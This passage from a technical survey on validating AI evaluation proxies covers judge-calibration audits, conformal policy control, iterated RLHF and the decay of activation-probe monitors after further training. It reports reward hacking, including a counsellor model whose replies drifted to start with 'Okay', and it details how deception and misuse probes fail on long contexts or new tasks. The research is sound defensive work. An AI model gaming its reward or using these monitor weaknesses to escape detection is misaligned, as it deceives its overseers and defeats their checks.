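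The paper attributes the problem to low coverage (a small β) and advises against reweighting when β is below 0.7. But for the larger model, α/√β is only 2.1, and the mismatch within T accounts for the remaining factor of more than 11, so a high β would not make reweighting safe. Strictly, the bound also gives no information about a deterministic judge's scores, because σ is zero if the same answer always gets the same score.

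Errors in the weights also contributed. The reseeded copy should have had weights of exactly 1, but its effective sample size before smoothing was only 26%. Landesberg and Narayan could not separate the two causes in the benchmark, but reweighting also failed for long answers in a simulation with exact weights. For medium and large changes in the policy, β fell there from above 0.8 at 25 tokens to below 0.01 at 400. They recommend generating fresh answers instead, and the current software no longer supports reweighting.

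### How many labels an audit needs

To detect a mean residual of size δ with 80% probability, using a two-sided test at the 5% level, a developer needs about

7.85 · s² / δ²

labels, where s is the standard deviation of the residuals. A sample audit on the software page for *Causal Judge Evaluation* has 48 labels, a mean residual of +0.007 and an interval from −0.05 to +0.06, which implies an s of about 0.2. The right-hand column below divides the 5% level among four policies, as in the benchmark.

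| Mean residual | Labels for one policy | Labels for each of four policies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 32 | 45 |
| 0.05 | 126 | 179 |
| 0.02 | 785 | 1,115 |
| 0.01 | 3,140 | 4,460 |

About ten labels would usually reveal a shift as large as the unhelpful policy's. Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 labels per policy. An audit can reliably detect a shift of about 0.08 with 50 labels and about 0.04 with 200, but they plan their evaluations around differences of 0.02 between policies. An audit of the recommended size can therefore miss a calibration error larger than the difference the developer wants to measure.

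It would be safer to pass a policy only if the whole confidence interval lies within a margin chosen in advance. With a margin of 0.02, this takes at least 385 labels even if the measured mean residual is exactly zero. The sample audit's interval includes zero, but it is also consistent with the judge overrating the policy by 0.05. The current software can return "inconclusive" as well as pass or fail.

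With 1,000 prompts and 50 labels, uncertainty about the calibration curve caused about 90% of the variance in the benchmark estimates. Given the relative costs of judge scores and trusted labels, Landesberg and Narayan calculate that labelling 17% of the answers would have been the most efficient use of the same budget. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares ways to get more precision from a few human labels, but leaves changes in response style between calibration and test to future work.

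### What a passing audit can miss

The trusted labels in the main benchmark came from GPT-5, and the software documentation describes the study as a "model-reference study, not human validation". GPT-5 and the judge had the same instructions, which were to rate relevance, helpfulness, clarity and completeness and did not mention accuracy. If both models overrate a fluent falsehood, the residual is close to zero. The documentation also reports a check against physicians' grades on HealthBench, in which two judges overestimated the share of criteria that answers met by 24.5 and 13 percentage points. Calibration with 5% of the grades brought the estimates within about two points. This result supports calibration against human labels, but the check did not test whether a calibration carries over to a new policy.

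A mean residual of zero can also hide rare, severe errors. Suppose the judge overrates 1% of answers by 0.9 and underrates the rest by about 0.009. The mean residual is then zero, but a sample of 100 labelled answers has a 37% chance of including none of the overrated ones. Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking the residuals separately in ten bands of the score, which would expose errors that cancel across bands but would miss errors that cancel within a band. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) calibrates separately for different groups of answers, and warns that this may not protect groups missing from the calibration data. To check for a rare harm, the developer has to count cases of it directly. Ruling out a rate above one in a thousand with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 randomly sampled labels, with no harm found in any of them.

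No policy in either experiment was trained on the judge's score. The unhelpful policy was instructed to mislead users, and the judge scored it well below the others. A policy trained on the score would instead move towards answers the judge scores highly, including those it overrates. The audit could still detect this shift. In the earlier example with padded outputs, the mean residual after training is −0.62, which is large enough to detect with a handful of labels. But the benchmark does not show how large the residual becomes under real training, or how much of the damage would be in answers too rare to appear in a sample of 200.

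## Using a safe policy's record to limit an untested one

An audit needs outputs from the new policy, and acting on those outputs may do harm. A developer with records from an older policy whose rate of harm was acceptable can use them to decide how far the new policy may depart from the old one. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a procedure for this with a statistical guarantee. The procedure builds on conformal calibration, a way of setting thresholds from past errors.

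### Conformal calibration

Suppose a model predicts how brightly a protein will glow. Laboratory tests of nine proteins outside its training data give these errors, in order of size:

0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 1.5.

An engineer wants a margin of error that will cover a tenth protein with 80% probability. If the ten proteins are *exchangeable*, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order, the tenth error is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest. It therefore has an 80% chance of being among the eight smallest of the ten, in which case it is no larger than the eighth-smallest known error. That error is 0.9, so the margin is 0.9, and a prediction of 3.0 becomes an interval from 2.1 to 3.9.

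This argument assumes nothing about the model or the distribution of the errors, and it works for small samples as well as large ones. But the 80% is an average over draws of all ten proteins, so it may not hold for a particular protein or a particular set of nine.

*Conformal risk control* extends the idea from margins of error to harm. Each output has a loss between 0 and a maximum B, and the developer adjusts a setting, such as the strictness of a filter, until the average loss over the past outputs and one imaginary output with loss B is at most a limit α. For example, suppose there are 99 past outputs, each with a loss of 1 if harmful and 0 if not. With B = 1 and α = 5%, at most four of the past outputs may be harmful, because (4 + 1)/100 = 5%. The standard version also requires that a stricter setting never increase any output's loss.

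### When the model chooses its own test cases

Protein engineers usually choose the tenth protein because the model rates it highly, rather than at random. This search favours proteins that the model overrates, so the tenth error is likely to be among the largest. *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) calls this situation *feedback covariate shift*. The training data shape the model, and the model determines which new proteins are chosen, but how brightly a given protein glows doesn't depend on how it was chosen. The old and new cases are no longer exchangeable, so a margin of 0.9 may cover far fewer than 80% of designs.

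Their remedy is to weight each protein by its density ratio, which is how many times likelier the design procedure is to propose it than the original sampling was. The new protein gets a weight too. If the nine old proteins each have weight 1 and the new one has weight 3, the old ones make up only 75% of the total weight. No finite margin can then guarantee 80% coverage, so the method returns an infinite interval. Because the design procedure depends on the data, the full method also recomputes the weights as if each old protein in turn had been the new one. Engineers with plenty of data can avoid this step by calibrating on proteins not used in training.

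Fannjiang and colleagues tested the method on a dataset with measured brightness for all 8,192 combinations of two fluorescent parent proteins, so they could check every design. They trained models on 96 to 384 proteins and drew designs with probability proportional to exp(λ × predicted brightness). For blue fluorescence, the intervals' target coverage was 90% and their actual coverage never exceeded 92.4%, so they were hardly wider than necessary. But with strong optimisation and little training data, many intervals spanned the whole range of brightness in the dataset.

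For red fluorescence, predicted brightness kept rising as λ increased beyond 2, but designs became less likely to have an interval entirely above the brightness of one parent protein. In a second experiment, on virus shells for gene therapy, more than 17% of designs had infinite intervals at the strongest setting.

An engineer can use these intervals as a warning about a given design procedure. If the engineer uses them to choose the procedure, the choice depends on the calibration data in a new way, and the guarantee no longer applies.

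### Restraining the optimised policy

Conformal policy control builds that choice into the calibration. It starts with a safe policy π₀, whose average loss is at most α, and an optimised policy π′, which developers may have trained in any way. It combines them into a restrained policy,

π_β(a|x) = min{π′(a|x), β · π₀(a|x)} / ψ,

where ψ rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. The restrained policy follows the optimised one except where that policy is more than β times likelier than the safe one to give an output. There, β caps the ratio before rescaling. A small enough β returns the safe policy, and a large one returns the optimised policy.

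In the earlier three-output example, let the old policy be the safe one and suppose that padded outputs are the harmful ones.

| Policy | Sound | Weak | Padded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 60% | 38% | 2% |
| Restrained, β = 1.3 | 80% | 13% | 7% |
| Restrained, β = 4 | 70% | 12% | 19% |
| Optimised | 30% | 5% | 65% |

With β = 1.3, the restrained policy produces sound outputs more often than either of the other policies. Like the optimised policy, it produces few weak outputs, but it produces fewer padded ones.

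A developer can produce such outputs without retraining, for example by drawing an output from the optimised policy and accepting it with probability min{1, β · π₀/π′}. With β = 1.3, this rule accepts every sound or weak output and 4% of the padded ones, so it takes about 2.7 draws to get one accepted output.

To choose β, the developer labels harm on a sample of the safe policy's outputs and searches upwards from the safest setting. The search stops just before the first β that violates

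Σ w_i · L_i + w_max · B ≤ α.

Here L_i is the loss of a past output, and w_i is its weight, which is proportional to how much more likely the restrained policy is to produce that output than the safe policy. The last term is the imaginary worst case, with the largest weight any new output could have. The weights, including that one, sum to 1.

Suppose the sample contains 60 sound, 38 weak and 2 padded outputs, and the limit is 10%. Before rescaling, a sound output has weight 0.5, a weak one 0.13 and a padded one β. The two padded outputs and the imaginary one contribute 3β to a total of 35 + 3β, so β can be at most 1.3. At that value the true rate of harm is 7%, which is below the limit because the calculation also counts the imaginary output.

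If the sample contains no padded outputs, the imaginary case still limits the policy, but β rises to about 4 and 19% of outputs are harmful. The harmful rate averaged over all possible samples is about 9%, which is within the limit.

### The guarantee

Prinster and colleagues prove that the restrained policy's average loss is at most

α + max(α, B − α) · ε,

where ε bounds the average proportional change in β when one calibration case replaces another. The result holds for any finite number of calibration cases and for any loss between 0 and B. It requires overlap in both directions, which a developer can ensure by mixing in a little of the safe policy. The extra term matters most when harm is rare in the sample. In the example, replacing one of the two padded outputs with a sound one raises β from 1.3 to 2.0.

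The theorem allows harm to fall as well as rise as β increases. In the example, if harm meant any output that fails the goal, its rate would fall from 40% under the safe policy to 17% at β = 0.5, then rise to 70% under the optimised policy. Standard conformal risk control does not cover this case. The new proof instead requires the policy to change smoothly with β, and capping the ratio ensures that it does.

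It also assumes exact weights, which would require summing over every possible order of the past data. The experiments use an approximation that treats all earlier policies as one mixture and estimates w_max from a sample.

### Medical answers and synthetic molecules

The question-answering experiment tests a related method, which adjusts a filter rather than a policy. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered medical questions, and GPT-4o split the answers into separate claims. The filter then removed claims with low confidence scores, and the loss was the share of false claims among those that remained. This share can rise as the filter tightens. For example, if only one of four claims is false and it has the highest confidence score, the share is 25% when the filter keeps all four and 100% when it keeps only that one.

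For limits from 0.5% to 10%, the realised share of false claims stayed at or below the limit. The filter also discards some true claims, but it kept at least as many as two rival methods did, and often many more. The theorem for this version assumes that each loss changes smoothly with the threshold, but the share of false claims jumps whenever a claim drops out. The result is therefore evidence about performance in practice. GPT-3.5-Turbo labelled claims as true or false by comparing them with reference answers, and the reported risk would not reflect errors in those labels.

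*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) comes closer to policy control for text. It uses labelled samples from a base model to limit the risk of a reweighted version of the same model.

The biomolecular experiment did restrain a policy. Its synthetic task imitated the search for better antibodies. A small language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols, some of which were infeasible because they contained forbidden pairs of neighbouring symbols. The safe policy had learned from about 50,000 sequences from a genetic algorithm. Ten further rounds of training pushed it towards higher scores.

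Without restraint, the share of infeasible proposals quickly rose above 80%. Conformal policy control held it to the chosen limit while scores kept improving. With limits above 60%, the restrained policies slightly outperformed the unrestrained one, probably because they wasted fewer trials on infeasible sequences. This is useful for a laboratory that can discard failures, but most safety applications would need a much lower limit.

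Two other tests used tighter limits. When a model chose which records to learn from, the method kept violations to its 20% limit on three datasets, and the model was sometimes more accurate than without the limit. In a two-dimensional search problem with a 40% limit, violations stayed well below the limit, while a standard search method exceeded it at all three settings tried. The restrained search found solutions about as good or better.

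### What has to stay fixed

The method assumes that the base diagram holds with harm in place of the goal, no hidden causes, and a selection node only at the output. Prinster and colleagues advise recalibrating if the contexts start to shift.

Harm must also be measurable on the safe policy's outputs. If a judge supplies the losses, the guarantee covers the judge's score, not the harm itself. Suppose the judge in the three-output example cannot recognise padded outputs and marks all of them harmless. With 100 labelled outputs and a limit of 10%, the calculation allows β = 5, and 22% of the restrained policy's outputs are padded. With 1,000 labelled outputs, the imaginary worst case has so little weight that the calculation allows the optimised policy without restriction, and 65% of its outputs are padded. More data makes the result worse here because it increases confidence in the wrong measurement.

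### Average risk and rare catastrophes

A limit on average loss may be adequate for frequent, minor harms, but it is much weaker protection against a catastrophe. A policy that meets a limit of one in a thousand can still cause a thousand harmful outputs in a million uses, and an unlucky calibration sample can make the rate higher. Some methods instead guarantee that the limit holds with high probability, which requires more caution. For models still in training, *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) bounds the running risk among released outputs at every point in a run, with an allowance that shrinks as outputs accumulate.

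Averages can also hide where harm occurs. When an AI agent calls a tool to make a payment, an error in the recipient's account matters more than one in the accompanying message. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) points out that the agent's average error can stay within its limit while the error in a rare, dangerous field exceeds that field's limit. It therefore gives each type of field a separate threshold and risk budget.

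Even with separate budgets, certifying a low harm rate takes a lot of data. With n labelled outputs, the imaginary worst case always has at least 1/(n + 1) of the weight. Certifying a harm rate of one in a million therefore takes at least 999,999 labelled outputs, none of them harmful, even if the new policy is identical to the old one. If the new policy can make some outputs 3.5 times as likely as they were under the old one, it takes about 3.5 million.

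The cap on the density ratio offers some protection that doesn't depend on labels for the particular harm. By construction, the restrained policy is at most β/ψ times as likely as the safe one to give any output in a given context. In the example, this factor is about 3.5 at β = 1.3. If the safe policy causes a catastrophe once in ten million outputs, the restrained policy would cause it at most 3.5 times in ten million. But to use this limit, someone has to know the safe policy's rate, and the calibration must not have raised β because it missed the harm.

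The cap also weakens when harm builds up over several steps. If each of an agent's ten steps can be 3.5 times as likely as before, the whole sequence can be about 276,000 times as likely. A useful limit must therefore apply to the whole episode. *G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) calibrates a rule that stops an agent based on a running record of the harm it has done, and bounds the expected total harm per episode. The guarantee requires new episodes to be exchangeable with the calibration episodes, which they generally would not be after further training of the agent.

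## Validating again after each round of training

When training has made a validation out of date, developers can label the new policy's outputs and refit the proxy to those labels, which makes it accurate again for that policy. But they usually refit the proxy to train the policy further, and this training moves the policy away from the outputs they just labelled. In the selection diagram, each round puts a new selection node at A, so the latest validation always describes the previous policy.

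The standard case is iterated RLHF, where developers collect new preferences on the current policy's answers in each round and refit the reward model.

### When a model shapes its own data

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study models whose use changes the data they predict. For example, if a bank's model rates an applicant as risky, the bank charges more interest, which makes default likelier. Let θ be the model's parameters, D(θ) the distribution of cases that arises when the model is in use, and ℓ(Z; θ) its loss on a case Z. Retraining replaces θ_t with

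θ_{t+1} = the θ that minimises E_{D(θ_t)}[ℓ(Z; θ)].

A *stable point* is a model that retraining leaves unchanged, because it already has the lowest possible loss on the data it gives rise to. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) applies this idea to language models. In that paper, θ is the reward model, and D(θ) consists of prompts with answers from the policy optimised against θ.

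Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a unique stable point if ε < γ/β, where

- ε is the sensitivity of the data. Changing the parameters by one unit moves D(θ) by at most ε in earth mover's distance, the least average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other.
- β is the smoothness of the loss. It limits how fast the gradient of the loss changes as the parameters or the data change.
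- γ is the minimum curvature of the loss. With a large γ the loss has a sharp minimum, which a shift in the data moves only slightly.

Each retraining multiplies the distance between any two candidate models by at most εβ/γ, so the distances shrink if this factor is below 1.

In an invented example, a reward model estimates the quality of answers with citations as θ, on a scale from 0 to 10. A higher estimate leads the policy to force in more citations, which makes every such answer worse. Their quality is 8 − εθ, or zero if that is negative. Each round, developers label the new answers and set θ to their quality. With the loss ½(y − θ)², where y is the labelled quality, β and γ are both 1, so the condition is ε < 1.

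| Round | Estimate, ε = 0.5 | Estimate, ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 3 |
| 1 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 2.75 |
| 3 | 5 | 3.88 |
| 4 | 5.5 | 2.19 |
| Eventually | Settles at 5.33 | Alternates between 0 and 8 |

The second column has a stable point too, at 3.2, but retraining moves away from it unless it starts exactly there.

Language-model training probably resembles the second column more than the first. Wolf and colleagues point out that no small ε generally exists, because a slight change in the reward can greatly change the optimal policy. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) likewise argues that optimising a misspecified reward can change the policy discontinuously. With a KL penalty of strength λ, raising one answer's score by δ multiplies its odds under the exactly optimal policy by exp(δ/λ). Wolf and colleagues used λ = 0.0001, so raising the score by 0.001 would multiply the odds by about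 22,000. Real training stops well short of that optimum. A stronger penalty would make the policy less sensitive to changes in the score, but the policy would also improve less in each round.

### Stable but bad

In the column that settles, the final estimate of 5.33 is exactly right. If the developers had held the estimate at 2, it would have been wrong, but answer quality would have been 7. Retraining would correct the estimate and make the answers worse.

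Perdomo and colleagues distinguish a stable point from a *performative optimum*, the model with the lowest loss on the data it produces. They prove that the two are close when the data change little in response to the model and the loss is strongly convex. But this loss measures prediction error, so even the optimum can produce a bad policy. A reward model has no error on a worthless answer that it correctly gives a low score. If it scores a good answer even lower, the policy may never write the good answer, in which case no label will correct the mistake.

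Some retraining loops have no stable point. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least ½, and 1 otherwise, so retraining alternates between predicting 0 and predicting 1 forever. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) avoids this problem by allowing a random mixture of models, and its stability result holds however the data respond. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) also does not assume that the data change continuously, and its method needs exponentially fewer deployments than earlier work.

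A mixture counts as stable if no single model would have had a lower loss on the data the mixture generates. In the alternating example, a developer could switch at random between predicting ½ and predicting a number just below ½. Half the outcomes would then be 0 and half would be 1, so no fixed prediction would have a noticeably lower loss. The mixture is almost perfectly stable even though each of its predictions is off by about ½.

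### Four rounds of feedback

Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds of iterated RLHF on a 410-million-parameter policy. A 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for the human labellers, and most of the proxies had 70 million parameters. In each round, the team labelled answers to 1,000 instructions.

Their most reliable method pooled the labels from every round and restarted the policy from the base model each time. The gap between the proxy and the gold score narrowed with each round, but the improvements levelled off after about three, and a small gap remained after the fourth. Averages also hid some of the disagreement. In every round, the distributions of proxy and gold scores diverged again once the policy had moved far from the base model.

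Pooling the labels from all rounds worked better than training on only the latest labels or on a constant-size sample from all rounds. This was probably partly because, by the fourth round, pooling used four times as many labels as the alternatives. But fresh labels also helped when their number stayed the same. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero when the KL divergence from the base model exceeded about 200. In the fourth, a reward model trained on only the latest 1,000 instructions avoided this collapse. Wolf and colleagues did not compare labelling 1,000 instructions in each of four rounds with labelling all 4,000 at the start, so the experiment does not show how best to spread a fixed number of labels across rounds.

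Restarting mattered at least as much. When the team used sampled labels and continued from the previous policy, the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. With the same kind of labels and a restart, it improved every round. Starting partway back towards the earlier policy helped on average but did not fix the worst runs. The theory of performative prediction also requires restarts, because it assumes that the same reward model always leads to the same data. If training continues from the last policy, the data also depend on all the earlier reward models.

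### Corrections that arrive too late

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) explain in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* why retraining the reward model may not keep up with the policy. New labels correct the scores of overrated answers the policy has learned to write, but by then the policy has learned to write other overrated answers that nobody has labelled. In their simulations, this was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent true quality. In that case, correcting one error can create another.

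Their remedy adjusts an answer's reward according to how labelling it would change the reward model. It lowers the reward for answers the reward model scores too high and raises it for those scored too low. Since the true error is unknown, one version estimates it from how scores changed in the latest retraining. For example, if an answer's score has just fallen, it is probably still too high.

They tested this on Llama-3.2-1B with 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. The practical version beat ordinary iterated training in 55% of the comparisons that had a winner, but 374 comparisons were ties. A version that used the simulated labeller's preferences to calculate the error won 63%. They trained only the reward model's final layer, so the results may not hold for reward models with more capacity.

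In a larger experiment, retraining the reward model was also not enough. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model as a clinical counsellor, using a reward model fitted to psychologists' preferences. The reward rose throughout, but the score on an outside counselling benchmark peaked at 3.69 and then fell, ending at 3.37. By the end of training, about 60% of replies began with "Okay". The team then retrained the reward model on the bad habits they had found, but this did not prevent reward hacking.

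Correcting the reward during the round worked better. Every five training steps, another language model read 32 answers and could add a penalty for one habit that the reward model seemed to favour. With these penalties, the benchmark score ended at 3.80. The correction was still reactive, since "Okay" spread as quickly as before until a penalty covered it.

### Matching gains instead of correlating scores

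*Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem*, a talk at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, treats this kind of loop as a feedback control system. Its example is the Watt governor, which adjusts a steam engine's supply of steam to match the demand. The engine spins a pair of weights. If the engine speeds up, the weights swing outwards and partly close the steam valve. If a heavier load slows it, the weights drop and open the valve.

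Optimising a surrogate relies on a similar match, in which each proposed gain in the surrogate brings a gain in the goal. According to the talk, this match matters more than the correlation between surrogate and goal, and optimisation stops being useful when the match fails.

Suppose a training run has six checkpoints with proxy scores of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and goal scores of 10, 16, 20, 22, 22 and 20. Successive one-point gains on the proxy changed the goal score by +6, +4, +2, 0 and −2, so training should have stopped at the fourth checkpoint. The correlation across the whole run is still a reassuring 0.81, but the decision to continue depends on the effect of the next step.

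A developer could apply this by labelling the old and new policies' answers to the same prompts, and accepting a round of training only if the new policy's answers get better labels. The governor responds to the engine's speed continuously, but in iterated training developers measure performance on the goal only when they collect labels, so performance can peak and start to fall between two rounds of labelling.

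### What labels cost and what they miss

Smaller gains take more labels to detect. If quality runs from 0 to 1 and the difference between two policies' answers to the same prompt has a standard deviation of 0.3, the formula for the mean-residual audit gives about 110 labelled pairs of answers for an average gain of 0.08 and about 1,770 for a gain of 0.02. Because gains shrink from round to round, the later rounds need the most labels.

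To formally guarantee that retraining stays within a distance r of the stable point, Perdomo and colleagues use far more samples. The number per round grows like 1/(εr)^m, where m is the number of dimensions in the data. With only ten dimensions, halving r multiplies the number by about a thousand. This many samples is sufficient but may not be necessary.

More labels do not remove errors that the labellers share. Suppose every labeller overrates confident answers by 0.1 and also makes independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.3. Averaging 100 labellers reduces the independent part to 0.03 but leaves the shared error at 0.1. Each round of retraining then teaches the reward model to favour confidence, and an audit with the same labellers would not detect this bias. *The Policy Cliff* discusses such a "performance illusion", in which human evaluators rated a model more highly because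 it had learned to exploit their biases. The experiment by Wolf and colleagues could not reveal this problem because it treated the simulated labeller's judgement as the goal.

Labels can mislead even when every judgement is right. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) deliberately trained a model whose better answers tended to contain the word "AI". They surveyed human labellers and found that in 36% of pairs only the preferred answer contained the word, while in 1.3% only the rejected answer did. The labellers chose the better answers, but their choices did not record why, so a reward model trained on such choices learned to reward the word as well as quality. After reinforcement learning, nearly every answer contained the word.

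Hahm and colleagues then tried five rounds of iterated RLHF, pooling the labels and restarting the policy each time. The word spread as before in the first three rounds, more slowly in the fourth and much less in the fifth. By then, in most of the new pairs, both answers contained the word, so the comparisons no longer favoured it. But answer quality also improved more slowly in the fifth round, because the reward model had learned quality and the word together.

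## Probes on a model's internal activations after further training

A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes while the model processes a text, whereas a grader or judge reads only the text of an answer. Developers record the activations for a few hundred labelled examples and fit weights that separate, say, honest statements from dishonest ones. They then freeze the probe and use it as a monitor. Running it takes little extra compute, because the model computes the activations anyway, and it may detect information that the answer does not reveal.

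### Same text, different reading

Let H_θ(X, A) be the activations that a model with weights θ computes on a context X and an answer A. The score of a linear probe is

M = v · H_θ(X, A) + c,

where v and c stay fixed once developers have fitted the probe. A frozen grader keeps giving the same text the same score. A frozen probe may not, because further training replaces θ. The selection node therefore points at the answer, which the new model writes differently, and also at the proxy, because the new model computes different activations on the same text.

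Suppose the activations have only two coordinates, and the probe flags a request when the first coordinate exceeds 1. Before further training, unsafe requests produce (2, 0) and safe ones produce (0, 0). Afterwards, unsafe requests produce (0.8, 1.8) and safe ones still produce (0, 0). The later layers have adapted, so the model gives the same answers as before. The probe now flags nothing, although the activations for safe and unsafe requests are about as far apart as they were.

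Since neither the requests nor the answers have changed, the density ratio w is 1 everywhere and χ² is zero. The earlier bound would put the error at zero, but it assumed an unchanged grader. Write M for the reading from the old model's activations on a text and M′ for the reading from the new model's activations on the same text. The average error under the new policy is then

E_π′[G − f(M′)] = Cov₀(w, ε) + E_π′[f(M) − f(M′)].

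The covariance is the familiar error from a change in the outputs, and the other term is the error from a change in the measuring mechanism. In the example, all of the error comes from the change in the mechanism. A developer who has kept the old model can estimate this error without labels by running both models over the same texts and comparing the readings.

Further training may also make some labels out of date. Whether a statement is a lie depends on what the model takes to be true, which training can change, so a probe for dishonesty may need a selection node at the goal as well, and new labels. Labels for harmful requests remain valid for a new model because they depend on the request.

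### New prompts and new weights

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, measured the two kinds of change separately. He trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models using XSTest, a set of prompts whose safe examples contain alarming words ("How can I kill a Python process?"). He then applied each probe, unchanged, to two successors of its base model. One was a *distilled* model, trained on a stronger model's written reasoning, and the other was the developer's chat model. He also ran every test on OR-Bench, which contrasts toxic prompts with harmless ones that sound dangerous. The table gives the AUC, the chance that an unsafe prompt scores higher than a safe one.

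| Base model | XSTest: base | XSTest: distilled | XSTest: chat | OR-Bench: base | OR-Bench: distilled | OR-Bench: chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.872 | 0.747 | 0.737 | 0.763 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.925 | 0.669 | 0.711 | 0.693 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.926 | 0.702 | 0.713 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.938 | 0.840 | 0.825 | 0.851 |

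The probes' performance fell by 0.09 to 0.24 on new prompts, but by no more than 0.015 on new weights. This drop was small even though the direction that separates unsafe from safe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35° during training. A probe responds only to movement along v, so part of the rotation may not have affected its output. The size of the rotation did not predict the drop in performance.

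AUC measures only how well a probe ranks prompts, but a monitor also needs a threshold for flagging them. At the default threshold, the base models' probes flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts when run on the base models, and 38% to 68% when run on the distilled models. As with AUC, changing the prompts hurt performance more than distillation did. At a threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts, the probes caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic ones.

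### Longer contexts and other tasks

Users can make a probe's validation unreliable even when the model hasn't changed. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They set every threshold on short prompts and, except where noted in the table, trained the probes on short prompts too. They then tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens, made up mostly of ordinary code.

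| How the probe combines tokens | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Learned weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| The same, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Highest average in any ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Highest single tokens (20 heads) | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |

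If a probe averages its scores over every token, a harmful request of 100 tokens in a prompt of 900,000 contributes only 1/9,000 of the average. Using only the highest-scoring tokens avoids this dilution, but a very long harmless prompt nearly always contains something that scores highly. The ten-token window worked almost as well as training on long prompts, which cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, but the same probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns.

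Only the contexts changed here, but the original data did not cover all the new ones, so the correction required either new data or knowledge of how the probe adds up its evidence.

The performance of deception probes also depends heavily on the task. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) reports that, on tasks they had not been trained on, probes had AUCs of 0.874 and 0.706 for two insider-trading scenarios and 0.606 for sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. Probes trained on these tasks reached 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869 respectively, so the activations contained the information needed to detect deception, but the original probes had learned a direction that did not suit the new tasks.

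One response is to use a different probe for each type of deception instead of a universal detector. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that the best single deception probe improved AUC by 0.032, whereas choosing the best probe for each type improved it by 0.108. They chose these probes after seeing the results, so 0.108 is an upper limit. Their synthetic tests suggest that developers could reach it if they knew the type of deception in advance, but that is hard to know for a model they do not trust.

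### Later checkpoints of the same model

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) found much larger losses in probe performance from training than Tsatsos did. Duan froze probes for four properties on two small chat models and tested 2,520 combinations of model, property, layer, probe and update, using the same labelled prompts before and after each update. *Quantisation*, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory, lowered the AUC by 0.05 or more in 1% to 3% of cases. Fine-tuning with small added weight matrices lowered it by that much in 43% to 54% of cases, and left about one probe in seven with an AUC below 0.70.

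Losses varied widely between properties. Duan's counts imply that after fine-tuning, at least 82% of the probes for personal information had lost 0.05 or more in AUC, compared with at most 12% of those that separate unsafe requests from harmless ones with similar wording. Two of the seven fine-tuning conditions trained the models to remove personal information, which may have disturbed the activations that the personal-information probes read. Small losses in AUC could also matter in use. For harmful prompts, the median AUC fell by 0.024 across all updates, but the share caught at a false-alarm rate of 1% fell by ten percentage points.

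Duan's most stable probes used XSTest, as Tsatsos's did, so the choice of property explains some of the disagreement. It can't explain all of it, because *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports clear losses on XSTest after a small amount of refusal training.

The token positions a probe reads may also matter. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared how six base models and their post-trained versions judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Post-training mainly changed how the models turned their representation of the text into an answer, though in several cases it also changed the representation. In the two models with checkpoints from each stage of training, the change from the middle layers onwards was in the activations after the text, where the model prepares its answer. Tsatsos averaged activations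 over the last eight tokens of the raw prompt, while Duan used the final token of a chat-formatted prompt, which comes after the user's words. This difference could explain why Duan found larger losses, though none of these studies tested that.

Reinforcement learning can also make a probe out of date. Tsatsos left it out of his study because the checkpoints available to him differed little from their base models. But in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), a frozen probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714 as a model trained on a coding reward. When the probe was refitted with fresh labels at each checkpoint, the score fell only to 0.792, so about half of the loss remained.

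Some probe designs stay accurate through more training than others. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) used probes to predict benchmark performance during pretraining. One type kept an AUC of about 0.75 from step 200,000 to the final checkpoint, while another type's AUC fell from 0.67 to 0.56.

None of these studies used the probe in training, so their figures may not hold when a developer trains a model against the probe's score.

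### Repairing the reading

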